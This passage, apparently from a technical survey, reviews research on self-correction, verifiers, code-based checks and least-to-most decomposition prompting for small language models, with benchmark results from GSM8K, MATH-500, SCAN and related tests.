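Every model lost accuracy on both tests. Some of the losses are within the noise, because the models other than GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions each instead of the full tests. But three wordings of the review instruction all lowered the scores of GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its answer about three quarters of the time, and when it changed one, it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one more often than it fixed a mistake.

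Huang and colleagues also found that weak comparisons had made self-correction look better than it was. One published method had copies of a model criticise each other's answers. It scored 83.0% on GSM8K using nine responses, while a plain vote among nine responses scored 88.2%. In another case, the task was to write text containing a given set of words, and the instructions for the revision were clearer than those for the first answer. A clearer first prompt scored 81.8% without revision, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1%.

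### Why the scores of small models collapse

The losses are much larger for small models. Kim and Yoon also tried self-correction on their eight models, and it scored below a single chain of thought in 43 of 48 combinations of model and test. The table compares the two methods on GSM8K and on StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions.

| Model | GSM8K, one answer | GSM8K, self-corrected | StrategyQA, one answer | StrategyQA, self-corrected |
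|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 2.4% | 0.0% | 49.1% | 0.9% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 6.6% | 0.0% | 49.5% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 11.5% | 4.6% | 53.1% | 19.1% |
| Falcon-1B | 32.5% | 0.1% | 58.5% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.3% | 17.9% | 54.0% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 38.0% | 22.4% | 55.0% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.0% | 0.3% | 52.0% | 51.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 49.8% | 4.9% | 45.7% | 51.5% |

Kim and Yoon attribute the low scores after revision to prompts of more than 1,000 tokens and the models' trouble following instructions. They do not report how many revised answers their program could read, but the scores suggest that many were unreadable. Bad reasoning about yes-or-no questions should give a score near 50%, and Llama-3.2-1B would still have scored 46% if it had reversed every one of its answers. It scored 3.6%, which makes sense if about 7% of its answers were readable and half of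 those were right.

The two models that seem to have kept their accuracy on StrategyQA, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, probably did not correct anything either. Both scored exactly 51.53%, and two other scores in the paper's StrategyQA results are exactly 48.47%. The two figures add up to 100%, as they would if some models answered "yes" to every question and others answered "no".

On GSM8K, the larger model of a family often lost more of its accuracy than the smaller one. Llama-3.2-1B kept 71% of its accuracy, while Llama-3.2-3B kept only 10%, a loss of 45 points. If poor reasoning were the main cause, the 3B model should have kept at least 71% too and scored about 35%. By this rough estimate, about 30 of the 45 points lost came from something else, most likely the long prompt and unreadable answers. The rest could come from poor reasoning or from these other problems.

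Separating the decision to revise from the revision itself avoids the collapse. In *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2024) kept the model's first answer unless a verifier flagged it. With prompts alone, Gemma-7B flagged 18.7% of its GSM8K answers and scored 36.3% both before and after revising them.

### How much a better verifier helps

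Zhang and colleagues wanted to find out whether a small model could learn to revise without training on text from a larger one. They built the training data from the model's own mistakes:

1. The model writes ten solutions to each training problem, and a program marks them right or wrong by their final answers.
2. The model sees a wrong solution beside a right one and writes feedback on each step of the wrong solution.
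3. A program discards feedback that miscopies the steps or does not end with the right answer.
4. The model revises the wrong solution using the feedback, and the program keeps only feedback that leads to a right answer.
5. A copy of the model trains on the remaining examples. It learns to criticise the first wrong step and write a corrected solution without seeing the right one.

For Gemma-7B on GSM8K, only 4,623 of 52,669 pieces of feedback passed the filters. The researchers then combined the trained reviser with three ways of deciding which answers to revise: a verifier trained on the model's own solutions, GPT-4, and the answer key. Before revision, Gemma's answers scored 36.3%.

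| What decides which answers to revise | Reviser without training | Trained reviser |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B itself | 36.3% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4 | not shown | 42.5% |
| Answer key | 37.7% | 47.4% |

Even with perfect detection, which the bottom row assumes, the untrained reviser repaired only about 2% of the wrong answers. Training raised this to 17%. Detection and revision were therefore both weak at first, and after the reviser improved, detection was the main obstacle. With Gemma's own verifier, about 3.9% of all problems ended with a right answer after revision, but the net gain was only 0.4 points because the verifier had also sent many right answers for revision.

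A verifier that is better at detecting errors can still lower a model's accuracy. One test compared verifiers for a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model that started at 42.7% accuracy. The researchers scored the verifiers by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of wrong answers a verifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The model's own verifier had an F1 of 47.3 and left accuracy at 42.8%. GPT-3.5 had a higher F1, 59.7, but lowered accuracy to 31.5%. GPT-4, with an F1 of 89.2, raised it to 46.3%. The model's own verifier flagged an answer only above a confidence threshold that the researchers had tuned to maximise accuracy, so it probably did less damage than GPT-3.5 because it intervened less often.

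Drawing more samples was more accurate than revising one answer. A verifier-weighted vote among ten Gemma solutions scored 39.5% on GSM8K, compared with 36.7% for one answer that could be revised. Revising the low-scored samples before the vote raised the score to 41.1%. However, revising one answer made Gemma take only about 1.4 times as long per question, while drawing ten samples made the system take about 4.5 times as long.

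#### Hints from a model that knows the answer

Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, tested models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on questions that each model had answered wrongly, so the models did not have to detect their own errors. Each model saw its wrong solution and the correct answer, wrote itself a hint that did not reveal the answer, and tried the question again with the hint. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.4 points across mathematics and commonsense tests.

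That figure probably overstates the value of the hints. The models retried only questions that they had failed, so they could not lose any right answers. They also sampled their answers at random, so a model with a 20% chance of solving a problem would have the same chance on a second try without any hint. Many hints were too general or contained logical mistakes. Gains tended to be smaller when hints were longer, and the models often repeated themselves or invented new parts of the problem.

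*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that self-correction works better when the model can go back to a particular point in its reasoning. The model writes its reasoning as separate thoughts, which makes errors easier to locate. With a perfect verifier, this method improved results by 15% to 31%, more than the same procedure did on ordinary chains of thought. Larger models located their errors more precisely, so small models probably benefit less.

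### Checking with code

Some small models fail at checking because they cannot do the arithmetic. In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho had Llama-3.2-1B check sums of 3 to 10 three-digit numbers. Half of the totals were right and half were off by up to 5%. The model's accuracy fell steadily as the sums grew longer, but most of the decline disappeared when it wrote a short program to do the check.

The same thing happened with the equation from the start of this section, which comes from MATH-500. In the second step, the model doubled 37 and wrote 374 instead of 74.

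| Step | What the model wrote | Correct version | The model's reread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3x − 9) / 2 = x + 37 | the same | correct |
| 2 | 3x − 9 = 2x + 374 | 3x − 9 = 2x + 74 | correct |
| 3 | x − 9 = 374 | x − 9 = 74 | correct |
| 4 | x = 383 | x = 83 | correct |

When the model reread its work, it approved the second step because multiplying both sides by 2 removes the fraction. That method is right, but the model did not redo the multiplication. In the last step, it wrote that x equals 374 − 9, which is 365, and still accepted 383.

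Next, the model wrote a program using SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The program solved the original equation, compared the result with 383 and printed "False", so the system discarded the solution. Because the program solved the equation independently instead of looking for the mistake in the second step, it could also have supplied the right answer, 83, but the method uses programs only to reject solutions.

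#### The full method

The system writes 64 solutions to each problem. A small model writes four programs to check each solution, and the system keeps the solution if at least one program prints "True". The same small model, trained separately as a verifier, then scores the remaining solutions, and a weighted vote picks the answer. The small model learned to write the checking programs from examples supplied by GPT-4o mini, a larger model.

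On MATH-500, the researchers counted what the code check changed among the 32,000 solutions by Llama-3.2-1B:

| | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Accepted solutions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written check only | 6,684 of 8,614 | 4,179 of 23,386 | 61.5% |
| Written check and code | 6,398 of 8,614 | 1,948 of 23,386 | 76.7% |

The code removed more than half of the wrong solutions that the written check had accepted, but it also removed 286 correct ones. For one problem, the solution correctly gave 3√3/4, but the program compared two forms of the same expression and printed "False".

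The table below shows how many points the code check added to final accuracy for each verifier size. The model that wrote the programs always had 1 billion parameters.

| Parameters in the verifier | Gain on GSM8K | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.7 points | 5.2 points |
| 3 billion | 2.0 points | 4.2 points |
| 8 billion | 1.5 points | 4.0 points |

On MATH-500, a 1-billion-parameter verifier that used code beat an 8-billion-parameter verifier that didn't. Code helped less on GSM8K, where the written check was already reliable. It helped most with algebra, number theory and counting, but lowered accuracy in geometry and on the hardest problems, where a small model probably struggles to turn the question into a correct program.

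With a process verifier, the code check also let Llama-3.2-1B beat a single greedy answer from Llama-3.1-8B. But the smaller model writes 64 solutions and 256 programs for every problem, and the comparison does not account for this extra computation.

The researchers tried the same idea on questions that need facts, using Wikipedia instead of code. On health questions, a vote among 64 answers by Llama-3.2-1B scored 31.1%, and discarding answers that contradicted the retrieved text raised this to 34.1%. Replacing the retrieved text with reference texts that GPT-4o wrote for each question raised the score to 43.0%. Much of this second gain may come from GPT-4o's own knowledge, because it saw the questions before writing the texts.

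### Training a model to check itself

Training could make a model a better judge of its own work. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5 models. One rewarded the model for solving mathematics problems, and the other only for judging correctly whether its own solutions were right, using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. Each model then judged solutions written by a different model.

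| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Before training, the smallest model was no better at judging than a coin flip, which would score 50%, and practice at solving did not help. For the largest model, practice at solving helped almost as much as practice at checking. The type of training therefore matters most for the smallest models, which most need a verifier that takes little compute.

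Checking practice also improved problem solving. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.4% on six mathematics tests after learning to check and 38.9% after learning to solve, and learning to check used about a quarter as many tokens. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 rewrote the beginnings of solutions and inserted mistakes, and the model trained to check recovered from them more often than the one trained to solve.

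Self-checking had little effect on voting. Chen and colleagues had the 1.5-billion-parameter model judge each of its samples and combined the judgements with a vote. On MATH-500, this raised accuracy from 55.2% to 56.4% (six problems) for the model trained to check, and lowered it from 54.2% to 53.0% for the model trained to solve. The baseline was also low. A vote among 32 samples from the model before training scored 52.2%, while Liu and colleagues reported 68.4% for voting with a Qwen2.5 model of the same size.

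Teaching a model to revise is harder than teaching it to judge. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes two problems that Kumar and colleagues found in 2024 when models learned from examples of corrections. Some models learned to correct the original model's errors but not their own, which had changed during training. Others learned to write a good first answer and then barely revise it. The 2026 paper instead used reinforcement learning to train models that reasoned poorly in Korean. When given 100 of their own wrong solutions from each of GSM8K and MATH, the trained models still did not correct themselves in Korean.

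### Why repeating the check is not enough

A model that judges its own work can repeat the judgement many times and average the scores. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, explain why this stops helping. Take one right and one wrong solution to the same problem, and let q be the chance that the wrong one scores at least as high. The error q splits into two parts:

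q = q² + q(1 − q)

The researchers call q² the squared bias and q(1 − q) the variance. Averaging reduces the variance but, as with voting, it removes the error only if the model tends to rank the pair correctly. If the scores follow a bell curve, averaging 16 judgements cuts a 30% chance of ranking a pair wrongly to about 2%, but raises a 70% chance to about 98%.

Buvanesh and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics, coding and puzzles, drawing 128 solutions per problem. As they used more computation for judging, the variance kept falling but the bias levelled off. They estimate that, with enough computation, bias accounts for 91% to 99% of the remaining error.

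Showing the model random groups of four solutions and scoring them together improved its judging. On the mathematics and puzzle tests, this beat the best earlier method by 2 to 7 points, but accuracy was still 14.3 points below coverage on average. Larger groups did not always help, and groups of eight increased the bias on coding problems.

Outside evidence can help select a correct answer with little extra computation. Yang and colleagues had five models, all much larger than the small models discussed here, write three programs for each of 100 coding problems. When each model judged which of its own programs to submit, 376 of the 500 submissions were correct. Many of the failures occurred because the judging step returned no usable choice, and submitting the first available program in those cases raised the total to 437. Running the programs on the example inputs and outputs printed with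 each problem, and submitting the one that passed the most, raised the total to 453 without any judging by the model.

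## Least-to-most prompting: solving easier subproblems first

In least-to-most prompting, the model first lists easier subproblems that lead up to the original one, then solves them in order with the earlier answers in its prompt. Voting, verifiers and self-correction instead start from a model's attempts at the whole problem. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli et al., 2022) introduced the method, whose name comes from educational psychology, where it means helping a student learn a skill through a progressive series of prompts.

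The main tests of least-to-most prompting used code-davinci-002, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model that gained 17.9 points on GSM8K from voting. A small model may therefore not reproduce the results.

### The two stages

Neither stage needs any training. The prompts contain a few worked examples followed by the new case.

1. Decomposition. The prompt contains examples of questions split into subquestions, followed by the new question. The model writes a list of subquestions.
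2. Subproblem solving. The prompt contains examples of solved subproblems, any subquestions that the model has already answered, with their answers, and the next subquestion. The program calls the model once per subquestion and asks the original question last.

The table works through the kennel problem, in which 3 German Shepherds each eat 5 kilograms of food a day and 2 Bulldogs each eat 3. The example counts come from the most elaborate prompts that Zhou and colleagues wrote for GSM8K.

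| Call | What the prompt contains | What the model should write |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seven examples of splitting, then the kennel problem | Three things to find out: what the Shepherds eat a day, what the Bulldogs eat a day, and what all the dogs eat a day |
| 2 | Four solved examples, the kennel problem, and "How much do the Shepherds eat a day?" | 3 × 5 = 15 kilograms |
| 3 | Everything from call 2, its answer, and "How much do the Bulldogs eat a day?" | 2 × 3 = 6 kilograms |
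| 4 | Everything from call 3, its answer, and "How much do all the dogs eat a day?" | 15 + 6 = 21 kilograms |
| 5 | Everything from call 4, its answer, and the original question | 21 × 7 = 147 kilograms |

The greedy solution from 2021 never used the number of Shepherds. Call 2 makes that mistake less likely because its question is only about the Shepherds' daily food. If the model still gets call 2 wrong, the error carries through to the final answer.

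The five calls together generate about as much text as one chain of thought. The prompts get longer with each call, but a phone processes prompt text about 50 times as fast as it generates new text, so the longer prompts add little time.

### What later calls need to see

Every solving call sees the original problem as well as the earlier answers. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of omitting the original problem by running 21 open models, with 1 to 24 billion parameters, through a fixed series of three or four calls. In one version each call saw only the previous call's output, and in the other it also saw the original problem. On 200 problems from MATH-500, Gemma-3-12B scored 15.0% without the original problem and 55.5% with it, the largest gap in their main tests.

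Three models gained nothing when the researchers replaced nearly all the problem's words with blanks, so the gain came from the problem's content rather than the longer prompt. In a three-call version, Gemma-3-12B lost 36.5 points when the first call listed only the quantities and the question, and 7.0 points when it also listed the relationships between the quantities. For the kennel problem, a bare list of 3, 2, 5 and 3 does not show which dogs eat 5 kilograms.

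Splitting the work can also lower accuracy when every call includes the problem. Gemma-3-12B scored 79.5% when it solved each problem in a single call and 55.5% in a pipeline that split the work across calls. The pipelines tested used the same stages for every problem, whereas least-to-most prompting generates new subquestions for each one, so the loss may not be the same size with that method.

Some methods deliberately hide the original problem from the model while it answers subquestions. In the "factored decomposition" of *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), the model answers subquestions separately, and a final prompt combines the answers. A misleading hint in the original question then has less influence, as long as the subquestions do not repeat it. However, the subquestions may also leave out something the model needs.

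### How it differs from similar methods

A chain of thought also breaks a problem into steps, but the model writes the steps in one pass without first stating which subquestions it will answer.

Plan-and-solve prompting also takes one pass, plus a short second call to extract the answer. In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) replaced the common instruction "Let's think step by step" with one that tells the model to devise a plan and then carry it out. The prompt contains no worked examples. With a GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 56.4% to 58.2%. Accuracy reached 59.3% with a longer instruction that also told the model to extract the relevant numbers and take care with calculations.

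The researchers' error counts help explain why the gain was small. Under the original instruction, the model got 46 of 100 problems wrong. It misunderstood 27 of them, missed a step in 12 and made a calculation error in 7. A plan mainly helps with missing steps, so even a perfect plan would fix only about a quarter of the errors.

Decomposed prompting sends each subtask to a prompt written for that kind of subtask. *Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the task of joining the first letters of several words. One prompt splits the text into words, another finds a letter in a word, and another joins the letters. Each prompt has its own examples, and a program or a search engine can replace any of the prompts. The model chooses each subquestion after seeing the previous answer, whereas least-to-most prompting lists all the subquestions at the start.

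A harder version of this task requires joining the letters at a given position in each word. Decomposed prompting kept accuracy close to 100% as the lists grew longer. Chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompts did worse, even when they described the same procedure. The model had trouble picking out, say, the third letter of a word, and decomposed prompting had room to teach that step in a separate prompt.

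The same paper reports a far larger gain on GSM8K from a much simpler split, in which one prompt solved the problem and a second extracted the final answer from the solution. Accuracy rose from 36% to 50.6%. The usual program looked for the words "answer is" and missed solutions that ended differently, so the extra 14.6 points came from extracting the answers properly, not from better reasoning.

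### Problems longer than the examples

Zhou and colleagues designed least-to-most prompting for easy-to-hard generalisation, which means solving problems harder than the examples in the prompt. They usually measured difficulty by length, such as the number of words in a list or steps in a solution.

#### Joining last letters

In one test, the model joins the last letter of each word in a list, so "think, machine" becomes "ke". The prompt's two example lists had two and three words, and the test lists had 4 to 12. In the decomposition stage, the model lists the first two words, then the first three, and so on. In the solving stage, it solves each list by adding one letter to the previous answer. The chain-of-thought prompt used the same two example lists but worked out every answer from scratch.

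| Words in the list | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.2% | 94.0% |
| 6 | 69.2% | 88.4% |
| 8 | 50.2% | 83.0% |
| 10 | 39.8% | 76.4% |
| 12 | 31.8% | 74.0% |

Chain-of-thought prompting remained less accurate than least-to-most prompting even with more examples. With eight examples, it reached 38.4% accuracy on 12-word lists, although its prompt was more than four times as long as the least-to-most prompt.

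With least-to-most prompting, each solving call is about as reliable on a long list as on a short one, and accuracy falls mainly because longer lists take more calls. A 12-word list takes 11 calls, because the first call handles two words. If each call succeeds with probability s, the whole list succeeds with probability s¹¹, so a score of 74.0% means that s is about 97.3%. The same calculation for 4-word lists, which take three calls, gives 98.0%. For chain-of-thought prompting, the corresponding figure per added word falls from 94% on 4-word lists to 90% on 12-word lists.

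The paper's five examples of failed chains of thought fit this. In each, the model found every last letter correctly but joined them incorrectly, for instance turning n, e, s and n into "ness". Least-to-most prompting makes each join smaller, but joining was still the main source of errors. Of 20 failures on 12-word lists that the researchers examined, 19 involved a dropped or added letter.

With least-to-most prompting, an older model, code-davinci-001, scored 19.6% on 4-word lists and close to zero on 12-word lists. By the formula, it got about 58% of the calls right at 4 words. At that rate, it would get all 11 calls for a 12-word list right about 0.25% of the time. Splitting a problem into many steps helps little if the model often gets individual steps wrong.

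#### Translating commands

SCAN is a test in which a model translates commands into actions. For example, "look thrice after jump" becomes JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK. Ordinary neural networks had failed on its length split, where the test examples have longer action sequences than the training examples.

Zhou and colleagues used 8 examples to teach the model to split commands and 14 to teach it to translate them. The command "look around right thrice and walk twice" splits into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice", and each translation builds on the ones before it. The chain-of-thought prompt used the same 14 translation examples but did not have the model split the command first.

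| Model | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 16.2% | 99.7% |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.0% | 76.0% |
| code-davinci-001 | 0.0% | 60.7% |

The best result had only 13 errors. In seven of them, the model treated "after" as "and" and so put the actions in the wrong order. Earlier systems that solved SCAN had special architectures and trained on more than 15,000 examples.

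### School word problems

The gains on GSM8K were much smaller. The main comparison used one example, a two-step problem about counting apples. The least-to-most version listed two subquestions and then answered them in a single pass, and a follow-up call collected the final answer. The chain-of-thought version gave the same solution without the list of subquestions.

| Steps in the expected solution | All | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
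|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 60.87% | 76.68% | 67.29% | 59.39% | 39.07% |
| Least-to-most | 62.39% | 74.53% | 68.91% | 59.73% | 45.23% |

Least-to-most prompting solved 823 of the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, 20 more than the 803 solved without it. It also solved 20 more of the 325 longest problems, 147 against 127, so the small gains and losses on the shorter problems cancel out. Even the gain on the longest problems is uncertain, since it is only about 1.6 standard errors if the two sets of results are independent.

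The advantage disappeared when Zhou and colleagues wrote better prompts. They used four solved examples from the GSM8K training set, some with many steps, and gave least-to-most prompting a separate decomposition prompt with seven more examples. Least-to-most prompting scored 68.01%, and chain-of-thought prompting with the same four solved examples scored 68.61%. They point out that most test problems no longer needed more steps than the examples. This suggests that least-to-most prompting had helped on GSM8K by handling problems longer than those in the prompt, and that including a longer example helps about as much.

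A small mistake in a prompt can matter more than the choice of method. In an earlier version of the paper, one of the four chain-of-thought examples stopped a step early, giving the $17 a customer spent instead of the $3 in change the question asked for. With that mistake, chain-of-thought prompting scored 62.77%, so least-to-most prompting seemed to lead by more than 5 points.

### Why the gains differ

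Suppose the model splits a problem correctly with probability d and then solves each of k subproblems with probability s. If every part has to be right, accuracy is

d × s^k

In the last-letter test, splitting the problem follows a fixed pattern, and the model did it correctly every time. SCAN commands have a small vocabulary and about 20 grammar rules, so splitting them is almost as routine. In both cases d is close to 1, and splitting makes each remaining step easy.

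A model has to understand a word problem to split it. To ask how much the Shepherds eat in a day, it has to see that the daily amount is useful and that it depends on the number of dogs, which is most of the solution. If the model splits only 75% of problems correctly (d = 0.75), accuracy cannot exceed 75%, however well it solves the parts.

On DROP, a test of questions about numbers in a passage, least-to-most prompting also raised accuracy, from 74.77% to 82.45% on non-football passages and from 59.56% to 73.42% on football passages. Zhou and colleagues think this is because most DROP questions are trivial to split into subquestions. They checked 20 failures and found 13 wrong answers to subquestions, 4 bad splits and 3 mistakes in the answer key.

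### Does a good split solve the problem?

Zhou and colleagues write that the model could solve nearly every GSM8K problem their method failed on when given a decomposition written by hand. They don't report how many problems they tried or how many attempts each one took. A person who knows the solution can also put much of it into the subquestions. For example, "How much do 3 dogs eat if each eats 5 kilograms?" leaves the model only a multiplication to do.

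In other experiments, good subquestions helped a lot but left many errors. Shridhar, Macina and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Generation of Socratic Subquestions for Teaching Math Word Problems*, gave GPT-3 the subquestions that come with GSM8K, one for each step of the solution. Its accuracy rose from 29% to 47%. They used an older GPT-3 model than code-davinci-002, with one example in the prompt. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes on the subquestions, so the result shows that the claim by Zhou and colleagues depends on the model, but does not refute it.

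In *Distilling Reasoning Capabilities into Smaller Language Models* (Shridhar, Stolfo and Sachan, 2022), GPT-3 wrote its own subquestions and then answered them, scoring 47.1%, compared with 27.5% for a chain of thought. The match with the 47% above is not very surprising, because GPT-3 also wrote the dataset's subquestions.

Giving a model only some of a problem's subquestions can be worse than giving it none. Shridhar, Macina and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model, to answer GSM8K problems with and without subquestions. It scored 5.45% with none, 10.46% with all of them and 3.35% with a random half. Shuffling the full set lowered the score to 8.94%.

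Patel, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Is a Question Decomposition Unit All We Need?*, had people split 50 questions from each of eight datasets, none of them GSM8K, into subquestions by hand. Using these subquestions corrected more than 60% of GPT-3's errors. The improvement was largest on mathematics questions, partly because a calculator did the arithmetic. The main cause of the remaining errors was a wrong answer to an early subquestion, which made later answers wrong too. Splitting a question into more parts did not reliably help, because each part was easier but the model had more chances to make a mistake. If a model has a 95% chance of answering each of five parts correctly, it gets all five right only about 77% of the time.

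Current experiments still separate errors in splitting a problem from errors in solving its parts. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) uses splits that people have checked, so that bad ones don't distort its comparisons. In a side test, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model usually wrote usable splits, but weaker models are less dependable.

### A new prompt for each domain

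A prompt that teaches a model to break down one kind of problem often fails on another. Zhou and colleagues give the example of "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Answering it means finding out when Aristotle lived and when laptops appeared, and examples about counting apples do not teach a model to ask those questions. Their experiments needed a separate decomposition prompt for each test, and DROP needed two, one for football and one for everything else.

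The method that nearly solved SCAN also needed a lot of work before it could handle more realistic language. Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, applied it to CFQ, a test in which a model turns English questions into database queries. They describe three obstacles:

- Real sentences have complicated grammar, so there is no simple rule for splitting them.
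- The queries use more than 50 types and relations, too many to teach in one prompt.
- The translation of a phrase depends on the sentence around it. "A art director" (the test's own wording) can refer to a person's job in one question and to the act of directing the art of a film in another.

Dynamic least-to-most prompting changes each stage of the method. First, a series of prompts has the model break the sentence into a tree of clauses, noun phrases and verb phrases. A program then searches a pool of 1,000 examples and picks between 4 and 35 that cover those parts. Finally, the model translates a series of increasingly complex sentences. Each one is a complete sentence because a phrase on its own may be ambiguous.

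The method scored 95.0% on CFQ, compared with 90.9% for the best earlier system, and used about 1% of the training data. On COGS, another test of translating sentences into a formal language, it scored 99.2%, just below the 99.5% of a specialised system. However, people had to design the parsing prompts and the example selection for each test, which supports the point by Zhou and colleagues that splitting problems does not carry over between domains by itself.

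### Combining it with voting

Each run of least-to-most prompting gives one final answer, so a program can run it several times and vote on the answers, as in self-consistency. Zhou and colleagues note that the two methods work together but that each also works alone.

Most of the gain with plan-and-solve prompting came from voting. Voting over ten samples per problem raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 59% to 73.7% with the method's longer instruction. "Let's think step by step" reached 70.7% with the same voting, so voting added 14 or 15 points and the longer instruction added 3.

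On 500 questions from CFQ, Drozdov and colleagues found that dynamic least-to-most prompting scored 94.4% with greedy decoding, while chain-of-thought prompting scored 87.2% with a vote among 16 samples. Least-to-most prompting was also more than twice as fast, even though it solves its subproblems one after another.

A program can also vote on each subproblem instead of on the final answer. Suppose a problem has four subproblems and the model solves each with probability 0.8, so a single run succeeds 41% of the time. Five votes on each subproblem raise its success rate to at least 94%, and the model then gets all four right about 79% of the time. Running the whole chain five times and voting on the final answers takes the same 20 solving calls but succeeds at most about 73% of the time, and only reaches that rate if the wrong answers are all different. Voting on each subproblem works better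 here because it stops an error before later steps can build on it. This calculation assumes that the model's mistakes are independent and that the split is right. If the split leaves out the Bulldogs, the final answer will be wrong even if every vote is unanimous.

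## Decomposition when the model is small

Decomposition works only if the model splits the problem correctly and then solves every part. A small model could be weak at either step or both. To find out which, researchers assign the steps to different models and swap one model at a time. If a small solver does much better with a large model's split than with its own, poor splitting was limiting it. If a large solver does about as well with a small model's split as with a large model's, the small model already splits well enough.

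### A large model splits and a small one solves

McDonald and Emami (2024), in *Trace-of-Thought Prompting*, had GPT-4 write a list of steps for each problem without solving it. A smaller model then solved the problem in a single call, with the steps included in its prompt. Least-to-most prompting makes a separate call for each part. The table shows scores on 200 GSM8K problems. The second column gives the solver's best score working alone with any of three ordinary prompts.

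| Solver | Working alone | Steps from GPT-4 | Steps from Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 23.5% | 50.0% | 37.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | 30.0% | 55.0% | 43.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.0% | 88.0% | 63.5% |
| WizardMath 7B | 82.5% | 81.5% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 95.0% | 83.0% |

Decomposition steps written by GPT-4 doubled Llama 2's score and added 15 points to Llama 3's, but did not help WizardMath, which had already been trained on mathematics. Steps written by Llama 3 8B helped only the two weakest solvers. They lowered GPT-4's score by 12.5 points, so a poor decomposition can mislead a model that would have solved the problem on its own.

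The gains were much smaller on 200 problems from a synthetic collection that is also called MATH but is not the source of MATH-500. GPT-4's steps raised Llama 3's score by 5.5 points and Llama 2's by 1 point, to only 8.0%.

A list of steps can contain much of the solution. In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. In the paper's example, GPT-4 writes steps such as "Calculate May's sales as half of April's", which leaves the solver only the arithmetic. McDonald and Emami disqualified steps that gave away the final result but did not count how often this happened.

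Newer models gain less. In *Think First, Diffuse Fast* (St Sauver, 2026), plans of about 100 tokens written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 82.0% to 87.7% on GSM8K and from 43.0% to 49.6% on MATH-500. The paper also tested LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, which fills in a whole masked text over many passes instead of writing from left to right. Sonnet's plans raised LLaDA's GSM8K score from 75.6% to 87.2%, but plans from Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters lowered it by 1.6 to 6.8 points. LLaDA's own plans made no detectable difference. Models that write from left to right might respond differently to weak plans.

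### A small model splits and a large one solves

In *Divide-or-Conquer?*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B, which is slightly too large to count as small here, as both decomposer and solver. The decomposer wrote up to three subquestions, and the solver answered them and then the original question. Besides GSM8K, they used Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that each combine two facts, such as when the longest bridge in the world opened.

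| Splits | Solves | GSM8K | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 65.1% | 54.4% |
| Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | 62.9% | 48.8% |
| Vicuna, trained to split | GPT-3.5 | 67.8% | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna | 28.1% | 32.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna, trained to solve | 51.6% | 40.8% |
| Vicuna | Vicuna | 28.5% | 29.6% |

On GSM8K, replacing GPT-3.5 with Vicuna as the model that splits problems into subquestions lowered the score by 2 points, while replacing it as the solver lowered the score by 37. Training Vicuna on GPT-3.5's subquestions more than recovered the 2 points. Training it as the solver also helped a great deal, but it still scored 14 points below GPT-3.5.

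The trained splitter also adapted better to new material than the trained solver. After training on DROP, the test of questions about passages, a splitter paired with GPT-3.5 scored 63.2% on GSM8K, while a solver trained on DROP scored 11.3%. Wu and colleagues suggest that splitting requires general understanding, which a small model can learn from examples, while solving requires a lot of knowledge.

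A repeat of the Bamboogle test used Mistral-7B. When Mistral-7B, with no extra training, split the questions into subquestions for GPT-3.5 to solve, GPT-3.5 scored 56.8%, three more questions correct than when it did the splitting itself. When Mistral-7B was the solver, it scored 40.0% both with GPT-3.5's subquestions and without any.

These results show which job matters more, but they don't show that splitting a problem beats a chain of thought. Without splitting, GPT-3.5 scored only 20.3% on GSM8K in this study, against 75.9% in the self-correction experiments by Huang and colleagues. The run without splitting cost an estimated 1 cent, against 76 cents with splitting, so GPT-3.5 probably wrote almost no reasoning in the run without it.

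#### Training a splitter on the solver's mistakes

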